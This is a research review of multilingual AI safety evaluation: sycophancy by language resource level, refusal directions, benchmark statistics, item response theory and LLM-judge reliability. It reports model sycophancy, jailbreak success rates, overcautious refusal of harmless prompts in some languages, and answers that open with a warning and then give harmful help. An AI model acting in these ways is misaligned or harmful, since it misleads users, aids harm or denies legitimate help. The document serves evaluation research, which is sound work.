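The models did not write any answers. For each prompt, Shah and colleagues prepared one reply that agrees with the user and one that refuses or disagrees, and calculated how likely the model found each:

score of a reply = sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens ÷ number of tokens

The model counted as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeable reply had the higher score. This method avoids having to grade garbled text in languages that a model writes badly.

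| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were more sycophantic in languages that are almost absent from training than in high-resource languages. Four were also clearly more sycophantic in low-resource languages. The developers of the other two, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, made a particular effort with languages other than English. Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, did slightly better in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one, but it had the largest increase of any model in languages such as Khmer. A shortage of data therefore seems to matter less when a developer has trained specifically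 for a language.

Shah and colleagues describe the increase as a collapse of alignment in which the model sides with the user. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation. A model that couldn't understand either reply would prefer the agreeable one about half the time, if nothing else made one reply more likely, and the six models average 48 percent in the last column. They may have lost their preference for the better reply rather than gained a preference for agreeing. This would also explain why the gap was about the same on neutral topics as on safety-critical ones (18.2 and 19.8 percentage points for Qwen 2.5).

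Several models chose the agreeable reply more than 70 percent of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, so guessing doesn't fully explain the results. But choosing between two prepared replies is different from writing one. A model that can't tell the replies apart in Lao might write nonsense when asked for help in that language.

Across the 38 languages, resource level alone explained 32 to 72 percent of the variation in sycophancy, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this to between 61 and 91 percent. Some increase was inevitable, because a regression with many categories and only 38 languages will fit well partly by chance. Shah and colleagues also found that sycophancy in models such as Mistral and Qwen rose with the number of tokens needed per word. Languages that split into many tokens also tend to have little training data,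 and the study can't separate the two effects, although Shah and colleagues call the result causal evidence.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal states offer another way to test whether safety training in English reaches other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) did this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result, *r*, is a direction that previous research has linked to refusal. They calculated the corresponding difference, *d*, for prompts in each African language, and then how much of the English direction it contained:

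retained share = (*r* · *d*) ÷ (*r* · *r*) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, if *r* is (4, 0) and *d* is (1, 3), then *r* · *d* is 4 and *r* · *r* is 16, so the retained share is 25 percent. The retained share would be 100 percent if the difference between harmful and harmless prompts were the same in both languages.

For literal translations of the harmful prompts, the middle layer that the researchers report in detail gave these values:

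| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10 percent, and half are negative. Swahili in Llama is the only clear sign of transfer. Languages with more data don't reliably have higher values. Twi, which probably has the least data of the four languages, has the highest value in two of the three models, although some of its prompts come from a different collection.

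These figures suggest that the models don't recognise harm in these languages in the way they do in English. They don't show how often the models would give unsafe answers, because no answers were tested. A model might also refuse for reasons that this one direction doesn't capture. The comparison doesn't include a language such as French, so it is unclear what value to expect in a language where refusal works well. Wang, Wang and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). Both findings may be right if the shared direction exists mainly in languages that a model handles well. The African study used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which handle these four languages poorly, and larger models could differ.

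### Is resource level or model family the better guide?

The early studies, the GPT models' results on MultiJail and the sycophancy results all suggest that models tend to be less safe in languages with very little data. This tendency is clearest at the extremes of resource level. Sycophancy rose for all six models in languages such as Khmer, while on LinguaSafe, models were on average about equally safe in medium- and low-resource languages.

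The evidence that model family matters comes mainly from Grok, which showed the reverse of GPT's pattern on the same prompts with the same judge. An evaluator who chose languages by resource level would have looked for Grok's problems in Javanese and missed the larger problem in English.

But model family is a less stable guide than the Grok result suggests. Llama's pattern flipped between two consecutive versions, and the GPT and Grok patterns both changed when the researchers switched benchmarks. The next round of training can change how a model behaves in a language, whereas the amount of Swahili on the web changes slowly. Last year's Grok result is therefore mainly a reason to test English as thoroughly as any other language.

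Both explanations may indirectly reflect what safety training a model has had in a language. Developers usually do more of it in languages with plenty of data, which would make resource level a fair predictor on average. The prediction fails when a developer makes a special effort, as with Sarvam-M. Outsiders rarely know which languages were in the safety training, so resource level remains a reasonable way to decide which languages to test first. It isn't accurate enough to predict a rate, or even which of two low-resource languages is safer.

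### Do models keep their order?

Many readers of a benchmark want to know which model is safest rather than each model's exact rate of unsafe responses. The ranking could be the same in Bengali and English even if every model were twice as unsafe in Bengali.

In the LinguaSafe results, eight models have consistent scores, and the rank correlation between their order in English and their order in each of the eleven other languages averages about 0.68. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and one around 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation is highest for Russian, at 0.98, and lowest for Hungarian and Korean, at 0.38 and 0.33.

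The English results therefore give a fair idea of how the models rank in other languages, but often not of which model is best. GPT-4o has the best score of the eight models in English and in seven other languages. Qwen2.5 is fifth in English but best in Chinese, Korean, Hungarian and Bengali. The bottom of the ranking is more stable, with Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 in the last two places in English and in eight of the other eleven languages.

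A model can also score well in a language because it is overcautious in that language. Ning and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had some of its best vulnerability scores in Arabic and Thai, but was also oversensitive to harmless prompts in those languages.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* gives a more encouraging result. The researchers estimated the safety of 61 model configurations with English as the baseline language, then repeated the estimate with each of the other nine languages as the baseline. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88. This probably overstates how well rankings of different models agree across languages, because several settings of one model will naturally stay close together and the estimates for each language also draw on data from the others. The study also included some very unsafe models, which are easy to rank in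 any language.

Model rankings are least reliable across languages when a model specialises in certain languages. In the sycophancy study, Sarvam-M was the best of the six models in both high- and low-resource languages, but fifth in languages that are almost absent from training data. A company choosing a model for Lao speakers would have chosen poorly if it had relied on Sarvam-M's results in Hindi.

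### Do the same prompts fail?

A model can have the same unsafe-response rate in two languages but fail on entirely different prompts in each. If it gives unsafe answers to 5 percent of prompts in Hindi and to a different 5 percent in Tamil, fixing the Hindi failures may not fix any of the Tamil ones.

*IndicSafe* (March 2026) is the study people are most likely to cite on this question. It used 500 prompts written in English about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, which native speakers translated into twelve South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. Ten models answered all the translated prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

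The paper's headline figure, a cross-language agreement of 12.8 percent, is the share of prompt-and-model pairs for which the answers in all twelve languages got the same label. If eleven answers were safe and the one in Odia was ambiguous, the pair counted as a disagreement. Because one differing language is enough, the figure doesn't show that a switch from Hindi to Tamil would usually change the result. The paper implies that it would when it concludes that judgments differ in nearly 90 percent of cases "when the language changes".

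Agreement across all twelve languages is a very strict measure. Suppose a model's answer to a prompt gets its usual label 84 percent of the time in each language, independently of the others. All twelve labels would then match for only about 12 percent of prompts (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). With four languages, they would match for about 50 percent. Adding languages almost always lowers this figure, so it isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of languages.

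Some of the disagreements have nothing to do with harm. The judge's instructions allowed it to label an appropriate refusal as either safe or a refusal, so two equally good answers could get different labels. A factually wrong answer counted as unsafe even if it was harmless. A 200-token limit on answers may also have cut off more text in languages that need many tokens per word, making those answers look ambiguous.

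The judge's mistakes matter even more here. In a sample of 400 labelled answers, the researchers found 33 unsafe answers labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe, an error rate of 12 percent. If such errors were independent, all twelve labels would be correct for only about 22 percent of prompts, so even a model that behaved identically in every language would score about that. The errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would raise that score, but 12.8 percent is still a poor estimate of how consistently the models behave.

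The differences between models are more informative. For each model, the researchers measured how mixed the labels were on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 2 (evenly split among the four possible labels). Grok-3 had the lowest average, 0.51, about what one or two odd labels out of twelve would produce. Mistral 7B had the highest, 1.35, closer to a split of seven, three and two. Since the same judge graded both models, judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

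Much of the inconsistency also consisted of unhelpful answers. Models gave more ambiguous answers and refusals in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi and Marathi, which have more data. The clearest failures came from older, small models. More than half of Qwen 1.5's answers in Odia were ambiguous, and Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

The study of 61 configurations is better suited to comparing individual prompts because it has ten answers per prompt in each language. Low-resource languages had more borderline prompts, which the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. With a single answer per prompt, as in *IndicSafe*, a model might refuse a borderline prompt in one language and answer it in another. This can look like a difference between the languages even when the model's answers would vary just as much within one language.

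The researchers used a statistical model to separate how hard a prompt is in general from how hard it is in a particular language. The remaining gaps were mostly specific to individual prompts, and the language and type of harm together explained only 8.2 percent of the variation in them. Knowing that a model is less safe in Javanese, or that it handles prompts about theft badly, therefore does little to help predict which prompts will be unusually hard in which languages.

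However, prompts that were unexpectedly hard in one language tended to be hard in several others, and a single prompt about theft accounted for seven of the fifteen largest gaps. Mistranslation partly explains that prompt's gaps, but a developer would want to know about them either way. A failure in one language is a good reason to try the same prompt in the rest, but a refusal in English is much weaker evidence that the model will refuse it in Javanese.

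## How far can results from a few languages be extended to the rest?

An evaluator can extend results from a small set of languages to the rest in two ways. One is to choose the tested languages at random, so that standard statistics can limit how bad the results in the untested languages could be. The other is to fit a statistical model to the results and use it to predict the missing ones. Random sampling gives wide limits that are easy to trust, but it is harder to tell whether a model's much more specific predictions are right.

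### What nine passes rule out

Say that a model passes in a language if at most 5 percent of its answers to harmful prompts are unsafe, and fails otherwise. If a share *p* of all languages would fail, the chance that *k* randomly drawn languages all pass is (1 − *p*)^*k*. This chance gets smaller as *p* grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which it is down to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

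| Random languages, all passing | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that passes a safety evaluation in nine languages could still plausibly fail in up to 28 percent of languages, or nearly 2,000 of the world's 7,000. A sample of twenty languages can include almost every grammatical feature, but a model that passes in all twenty could still plausibly fail in up to one language in seven. If it fails in one of the twenty, that upper bound rises to about 22 percent.

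The calculation is valid even though languages in the same family tend to resemble each other, because it only requires that every language had the same chance of selection. If the claim covers only 100 languages and the evaluator tests 20 of them, the bound falls slightly, from 14 to 12 percent.

The bound applies to languages in which the model would fail the test, but a model can pass by luck. With 300 prompts and a true unsafe-response rate of 6 percent, a model would stay within the 5 percent limit more than a quarter of the time.

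This method does not work for a hand-picked set of languages. Suppose a model serves 100 languages, passes in the 20 where its developer did safety training, and fails in 60 of the other 80. An evaluator who picks nine well-known languages will probably pick them from the 20 and see nine passes. The formula would then give an upper bound of 28 percent for the share of languages in which the model fails, when the true share is 60 percent. If the nine languages were drawn at random from the 100, all nine would pass only about once in 7,000 draws.

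The 28 percent bound therefore doesn't apply to FineWeb2's nine canary languages or to a MaxMin sample, since neither is a random draw.

Drawing nine languages at random from all 7,000 would be valid but nearly useless, because by Joshi and colleagues' count about eight of them would have virtually no data. It is more realistic to draw from a list of languages that people can test, but the bound then applies only to the languages on that list.

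The formula also counts languages rather than people. An evaluator concerned with the share of users at risk can draw languages with probabilities proportional to their numbers of users, allowing repeats. The same formula then gives an upper limit on the share of users whose language would fail.

### The chance of including the worst language

If an evaluation picks *k* languages at random from a list of *N*, the chance that they include the single worst one is *k*/*N*. This is 20 percent for 20 languages out of 100 and 0.3 percent for 20 out of 7,000.

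Even if a model's average rate of unsafe responses across languages is low, a person who wants harmful help could get it by switching to the one language in which the model is unsafe.

A random sample of languages is more likely to include one with a high failure rate than the one with the highest. If 20 languages are drawn at random from 100, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one of the worst five is among them, and the worst language in the sample is on average about the fifth worst of the 100. This is reassuring if failure rates decline gradually from the worst language to the next. If the model fails 40 percent of the time in one language and under 5 percent in the rest, the sample will probably miss that language.

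An evaluator with good reasons to suspect certain languages can have a better than *k*/*N* chance of including the least safe one. Such reasons are hard to find, though, because the least safe language varies between models and sometimes between two versions of the same model.

### More languages or more prompts?

For the average over languages, the error has two sources. The sample may contain unusually safe or unsafe languages, and the measured rate in each language is itself uncertain. With *k* random languages and *n* prompts in each, the standard error of the average is:

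error = √( *B* ÷ *k* + *W* ÷ (*k* × *n*) )

Here *B* is the variance of the true rates between languages, and *W* is the variance of single answers within a language. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so *B* is 36. If the overall unsafe-response rate is 10 percent and each answer is scored 0 (safe) or 100 (unsafe), *W* is 10 × 90, or 900.

An evaluator with 3,000 prompts could use 300 in each of 10 languages, which makes the sum under the root 3.6 + 0.3 and the error about 2.0 points. Using 150 in each of 20 languages reduces the error to about 1.4 points, because the term for differences between languages falls from 3.6 to 1.8 while the other term stays at 0.3.

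| Languages × prompts | Error of the average (points) | Error of one language's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 600 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 × 300 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 × 150 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 60 × 50 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

The spread of 6 points is invented, but it isn't unreasonably large. The rates for Grok models in English, Javanese, Swahili and Bengali have a standard deviation of about 4 points, which would give an error of 1.4 points for 10 languages and 1.0 for 20.

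Even a very large set of prompts can't make up for having few languages. M-ALERT has 15,000 prompts in each of five languages. If those five were a random sample with the invented spread, the error of their average would be 2.7 points, the same as with 600 prompts per language.

The last column of the table shows how much precision an evaluator loses in each language by adding more languages. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 10 percent in Swahili could easily come from a true rate of 4 or 18 percent. That is too imprecise to assess Swahili in particular or to identify the worst language.

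Adding a language also costs more than adding a prompt. If the fixed cost of adding a language equals the cost of *F* prompts, the most efficient number of prompts per language is √(*F* × *W* ÷ *B*). For *F* = 100 and the invented variances, this comes to 50. The evaluator could test 26 languages with 50 prompts each for the price of 10 languages with 300 each, and reduce the error from 2.0 to 1.4 points.

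Nobody knows *B* in advance, but an evaluator can estimate the error from the results by dividing the standard deviation of the measured rates by the square root of the number of languages. For example, rates of 1, 2, 5 and 12 percent in four randomly chosen languages average 5 percent, with an error of 2.5 points. Because four languages give only a rough estimate of the spread, the 95 percent interval runs from zero to about 13 percent.

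### The same prompts in every language

The formula assumes that each language gets its own random selection of prompts. Most benchmarks translate the same prompts into every language, so if those prompts happen to be unusually easy to refuse, the model will look safer than it is in every language. Adding languages doesn't reduce this error.

If 400 of the 900 units of variance come from differences between prompts that persist across languages, the sum under the root gains a term of 400 ÷ *n*, and the remaining 500 units are still divided by the total of 3,000 answers. The error becomes 2.3 points for 10 languages with 300 prompts and 2.2 for 20 languages with 150. The second design loses nearly all of the gain from its extra languages because it uses only half as many different prompts.

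Capability testing has a similar problem. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) translated 100 templates for school maths problems into 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each template by changing names and numbers. One model's score in one language still had a standard error of 2.29 points. More versions of the same templates would reduce the error only slightly, and halving it would take 400 templates.

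When every language is tested with the same prompts, a flaw in a prompt can also affect the results in all of them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* used MultiJail's 315 prompts in all ten languages. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording, and it judged 45 of the prompts to be harmless or open to a harmless reading. A model that answers one of these may be marked as unsafe in all ten languages.

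Using different prompts in each language would remove most of the shared error but make languages harder to compare, since the Swahili prompts, for example, might happen to be harder. Shared prompts are therefore better for finding differences between languages, and separate prompts are better for estimating the average. An evaluator who wants to do both could use some of each.

### An equation for a single answer

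Testing a random sample of languages can put an upper limit on the share in which a model fails, but it can't show whether the model fails in a particular untested language, such as Javanese. Researchers can try to predict that result with a statistical model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* used item response theory, which psychologists and educators developed for exams. In this theory, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. Here the test-taker is a language model, its ability is its safety, and a difficult prompt is one that tends to get unsafe answers.

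The researchers extended the usual equation with terms for language:

chance of a safe answer = *S*( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function *S*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when *x* is 0 and 0.88 when *x* is 2. The table explains the other terms and gives invented values for one prompt:

| Term | Meaning | Depends on | In English | In another language |
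|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How difficult the prompt is in English | Prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | How difficult the language is in general | Language | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict | Prompt and language | 0 | 0.45 |
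| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt | 2 | 2 |

In English, the number inside *S* is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, so the chance of a safe answer is 0.88. In the other language, it is 2 × (1.3 − 1.15) = 0.3, and the chance drops to 0.57.

Without τ, the chance would be 0.77, so more than half of the drop is specific to this prompt in this language. The developer would do well to check the prompt and its translation before concluding that the model is unsafe in the language. The size of the drop also depends on α. If α were 1 and everything else stayed the same, the chance would fall only from 0.73 to 0.54.

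### How the terms are kept apart

Several combinations of terms fit the same answers equally well. If every prompt gets less safe answers in Thai, the equation could describe this with either a higher γ for Thai or a higher τ for each Thai prompt. The researchers needed additional assumptions to choose between these explanations.

They set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, which makes English the baseline. They also picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave most similarly across languages, and kept τ close to zero for these. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pushes most values of τ towards zero but allows a few large ones.

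The choice of anchors is a weak point, because the researchers had to judge which prompts behave alike across languages before they had a common scale for those languages. They tested their method on simulated data where they knew which prompts had changed. When half of the prompts became harder in other languages and none became easier, 60 percent of the chosen anchors had changed, compared with 50 percent for anchors chosen at random. The method did much better in a simulation based on their own results, where 27 percent of the chosen anchors had changed, but they acknowledge that this check is partly circular.

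The results also depend on the baseline language. The lists of the 100 largest values of τ under two different baselines shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but a developer shouldn't treat any single τ as a fixed property of a prompt.

The equation also uses the same α for a prompt in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The study tested about 100 open models on translated questions from two capability benchmarks, MGSM (maths in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (exam questions in 7), and fitted separate equations for each language. It then measured how closely the rankings of the questions agreed across languages, from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). On MGSM, agreement was about 0.53 for difficulty, but only 0.19 for the sharpness that α describes.

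Dhar and colleagues found that, after allowing for some languages being harder overall, difficulty differed significantly from English in 48 percent of the MGSM questions they tested and 32 percent of the Global MMLU ones. This fits poorly with the idea that only a few prompts behave differently in each language. But a maths question may become harder in translation for reasons that don't apply to a harmful request, and all the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The result is a reason to check the assumption for safety, but it doesn't prove that the assumption fails.

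*Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) proposes another version of the method that also lets a question's difficulty differ between languages. This version is meant to reduce the cost of testing in many languages and to identify questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture.

### Shortening the test

Item response theory can also help evaluators balance the number of languages against the number of prompts. If results in one language show which prompts are most informative, an evaluator could use only those prompts in the next language and use the time saved to test more languages.

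Dhar and colleagues tested this by selecting half of the questions in one language and checking whether they ranked models in another language in the same order as the full test. They selected the questions using some of the models and checked the rankings on the rest. On Global MMLU, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 with the simplest equation, which uses only difficulty. It was 0.78 with an equation that adds a sharpness term, even though that equation described the first language better.

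On MGSM, all the equations gave correlations of about 0.95 or 0.96, but a random half of the questions gave similar correlations. An evaluator who needs a shorter maths test can therefore draw questions at random. The same may not hold for harmful prompts, where a few difficult ones may account for most of the unsafe answers.

### Predicting a language that was held out

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested whether the safety equation could predict results by hiding some of the data, fitting the equation to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden answers. The paper measured success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer had a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

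| Hidden data | Full equation | Equation without τ | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the results | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| One whole family of models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

These figures are averages over repeated tests. For the random fifth, pooling the predictions instead gives 0.940, the figure in the paper's abstract.

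The first row is an easy test, since the data used to fit the equation usually included other models' answers to the same prompt in the same language. Holding out a language is much closer to what an evaluator needs, and an AUC of 0.875 is impressive. AUCs for individual languages ranged from 0.765 to 0.910.

The equation's advantage over simpler methods is less impressive than it looks. Most of those methods need results from the language being predicted, so they can only guess when those results are withheld. The one that scored 0.701 uses each model's overall rate but no information about the prompts, whereas the equation was fitted to results for all 315 prompts in nine other languages. The researchers didn't include an obvious alternative, which is to look up how often models had answered the same prompt safely in those nine languages. That might have come close to the equation's 0.875.

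The test also doesn't show how well the equation would do with new prompts. For a new family of models, looking up how other families had answered the same prompt in the same language worked better than the full equation.

### A good ranking with the wrong rate

A held-out language has no results from which to estimate its γ, its τ values or each model's δ, so the researchers had to set these some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. The AUC is the same with and without τ, which suggests that τ contributed nothing and may have been zero for every prompt.

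Setting all three terms to zero would make the equation the same as for English. It would then have predicted an unsafe-response rate near 22 percent for Grok in Bengali, because that was Grok's rate in English. The measured rate in Bengali was 12.3 percent.

Such an error can go unnoticed because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the equation gives four Swahili answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 of being safe, but only the first two are safe. Both safe answers rank above both unsafe ones, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But the predictions imply an unsafe-response rate of 12.5 percent, while the true rate is 50 percent.

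To trust a predicted rate, an evaluator needs evidence that the predictions are calibrated. For example, about 80 percent of the answers given a 0.8 chance of being safe should be safe. The paper shows good calibration when a random fifth of the results is hidden, but doesn't report calibration for a held-out language. The 0.875 therefore supports using the equation to decide which prompts to try first in a new language, but not to report a rate for that language.

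An evaluator with results in twenty languages could run the missing check by hiding each language in turn, predicting its unsafe-response rate from the other nineteen, and recording the error. The average error would be a reasonable estimate of the error in similar untested languages. A prediction method is worth using only if it is more accurate than taking the average rate of the other nineteen languages.

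### Predicting capability in untested languages

Capability researchers have already checked whether results from some languages can predict results in another. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested models on maths problems in 15 languages. They hid the scores for one language at a time and predicted them from features of the languages and models. The language features were mainly the number of pages in Common Crawl and grammatical distance from English, and the model features included size and whether the model reasons before answering.

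Their prediction of a language's average score over all models was off by 3.2 percentage points, and their prediction of one model's score in one language was off by 6.0 points. When the method also had results from ten templates in the hidden language, these errors fell to 2.4 and 4.2 points.

The predictions were most accurate for patterns that the models shared. The language features explained 92 percent of the variation between languages, but only 23 percent of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Apertus-70B, for instance, solved 23 percent of the English problems, while the prediction based on its size and the language was 75 percent. This is worrying for safety, because the differences between Grok and GPT are the kind that the features predict badly.

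An error of 6 points is also more serious for safety than for maths. It hardly matters whether a model solves 70 or 76 percent of school problems, but every Claude and DeepSeek configuration in the safety study gave unsafe responses less than 5 percent of the time overall. With an error of 6 points, an evaluator could not distinguish these models from ones that are twice as unsafe.

Ten test items would probably also help less, because a model with a true unsafe-response rate of 5 percent will give no unsafe answers to ten prompts 60 percent of the time.

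Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS (RE)AGENT*, tried to predict missing scores from published papers. Their system uses several AI agents that search the papers, look up linguistic features and run calculations. The tasks were code generation, maths, question answering, text classification, summarisation and translation. Mittal and colleagues hid some of the papers and asked the system for scores they contained, on a scale from 0 to 100:

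| What the remaining papers covered | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Same language, same model family | 9.4 |
| Same language, other model families | 10.3 |
| A similar language, same model family | 9.0 |
| A distant language, same model family | 11.7 |
| Other languages and other model families | 11.9 |

The system's overall error was 10.4 points, compared with 16.5 for GPT-4.1 alone. Results for distant languages were harder to predict than results for similar ones, but the difference was small compared with the 9.4-point error that remained even when the papers covered the right language and model family. Much of the error probably comes from differences between papers and between versions of a model. The system was also poor at comparisons, such as naming the best model for a language, and got only 21.6 percent of them right.

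A simpler approach is to measure how well a model translates. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared translation quality with results on nine benchmarks for 14 models. For one of them, Phi-4, the typical correlation was around 0.9. The paper recommends translation as a first check that needs few resources, followed by direct tests of particular tasks.

The maths study doesn't cover safety, and Mittal and colleagues list safety among the subjects their benchmark leaves out. They also say their predictions shouldn't replace direct testing when the stakes are high. Of the prediction methods discussed above, only the item response equation has been tested on safety data from held-out languages.

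Capability predictions can still help an evaluator choose which languages to test by identifying those a model handles well enough to answer a harmful request in detail. The evaluator then has to test the model directly in those languages to learn whether it refuses.

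## When is a difference between languages a measurement error?

When an evaluator tests a model directly in English and Swahili, the two unsafe-response rates can differ even if the model behaves identically in both languages. There are four common reasons, and each can make a language look either safer or less safe than it is:

| Problem | How the language can look safer | How it can look less safe |
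|---|---|---|
| A mistranslated prompt | The request loses its harmful meaning, and a harmless answer counts as safe | The model answers a request that now sounds innocent, and the judge still sees harm |
| A judge that grades the language badly | It misses harmful details | It mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one |
| A confused or wrong-language answer | Nonsense harms nobody, so it counts as safe | The judge marks it down for being irrelevant |
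| Random variation between runs | A lucky run | An unlucky run |

All four tend to be worse in low-resource languages. Translation systems and judges were trained on less text in these languages, fewer people can check their output, and the tested model interprets prompts less accurately and answers less consistently.

### The joint test in ten languages

Vij and colleagues describe an exercise run partly to learn how far evaluators can trust an LLM judge outside English. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

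The full English set had 699 prompts from three existing benchmarks: 251 on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's instructions), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated all or part of it into the other nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then graded the answers too.

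On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The institutes don't reveal which model is which. Results were usually slightly better in English, and those in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. The Japanese team reports that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English, and against the other 33 percent of the time in Japanese and 23 percent in English. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in several other languages.

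These acceptability figures rest on the human labels, but human graders can also create differences between languages. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different labels, the answers themselves differed in more than 80 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the graders had treated similar answers differently. For example, an English grader found one answer too vague to act on, while a French grader found a similar answer detailed enough.

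The judge and the human graders disagreed at very different rates:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

Resource level doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more data than Swahili. The tests also differed between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi sets had no jailbreak prompts, and those prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language whose set included them. With the full set, Farsi might well have ranked higher.

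The figures also seem to mix disagreements about safety with disagreements about refusal. The French team found that the judge and the graders agreed on acceptability 97 percent of the time, so most of the 8.3 percent probably concerns refusals. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer. Farsi answers often put an explanation before the refusal, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite. An evaluator who used this judge to count refusals would underestimate how often the models refuse in Farsi.

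The results come from only one run per language, although the institutes had repeated the test in a few languages beforehand and got consistent totals. Most languages had few graders, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. The four reviewers for Korean often disagreed, and sometimes one changed their mind on a second reading. The Japanese team notes that graders could see the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

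### How a judge can miss half of the unsafe answers

The Japanese team published the most detailed comparison, covering 800 answers to prompts from AILuminate:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 40 | 19 |

Every error the judge made on acceptability was to accept an answer that a person found unacceptable, which made the models look safer. Relying on the judge would have put Model 1's share of unacceptable answers at 10 percent, when people found 20 percent. In most languages, the typical cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

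The judge and the graders still agreed on the acceptability of 93 percent of the answers, but a judge that called every answer acceptable would have agreed with the graders on 86 percent, because most answers were acceptable. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, reports that GPT-5 agreed with people 93.41 percent of the time on average across ten languages. GPT-5 may have been a much better judge than the Japanese one, but the percentage alone can't show this.

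Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to about 0.60 for the Japanese answers, close to the 0.64 that *IndicSafe* reported. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a separate benchmark, found 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi on a safe-or-unsafe scale. A judge can therefore do well outside English, though all three of these languages have far more text available than most languages do.

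Judges may also be better at recognising refusals than harm. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had people check 185 answers to prompts that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish. Both judges agreed with people more closely on whether the model had refused than on whether it had given unsafe help. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a study in 28 languages in which models used as graders struggled with harm that depends on context, such as veiled insults.

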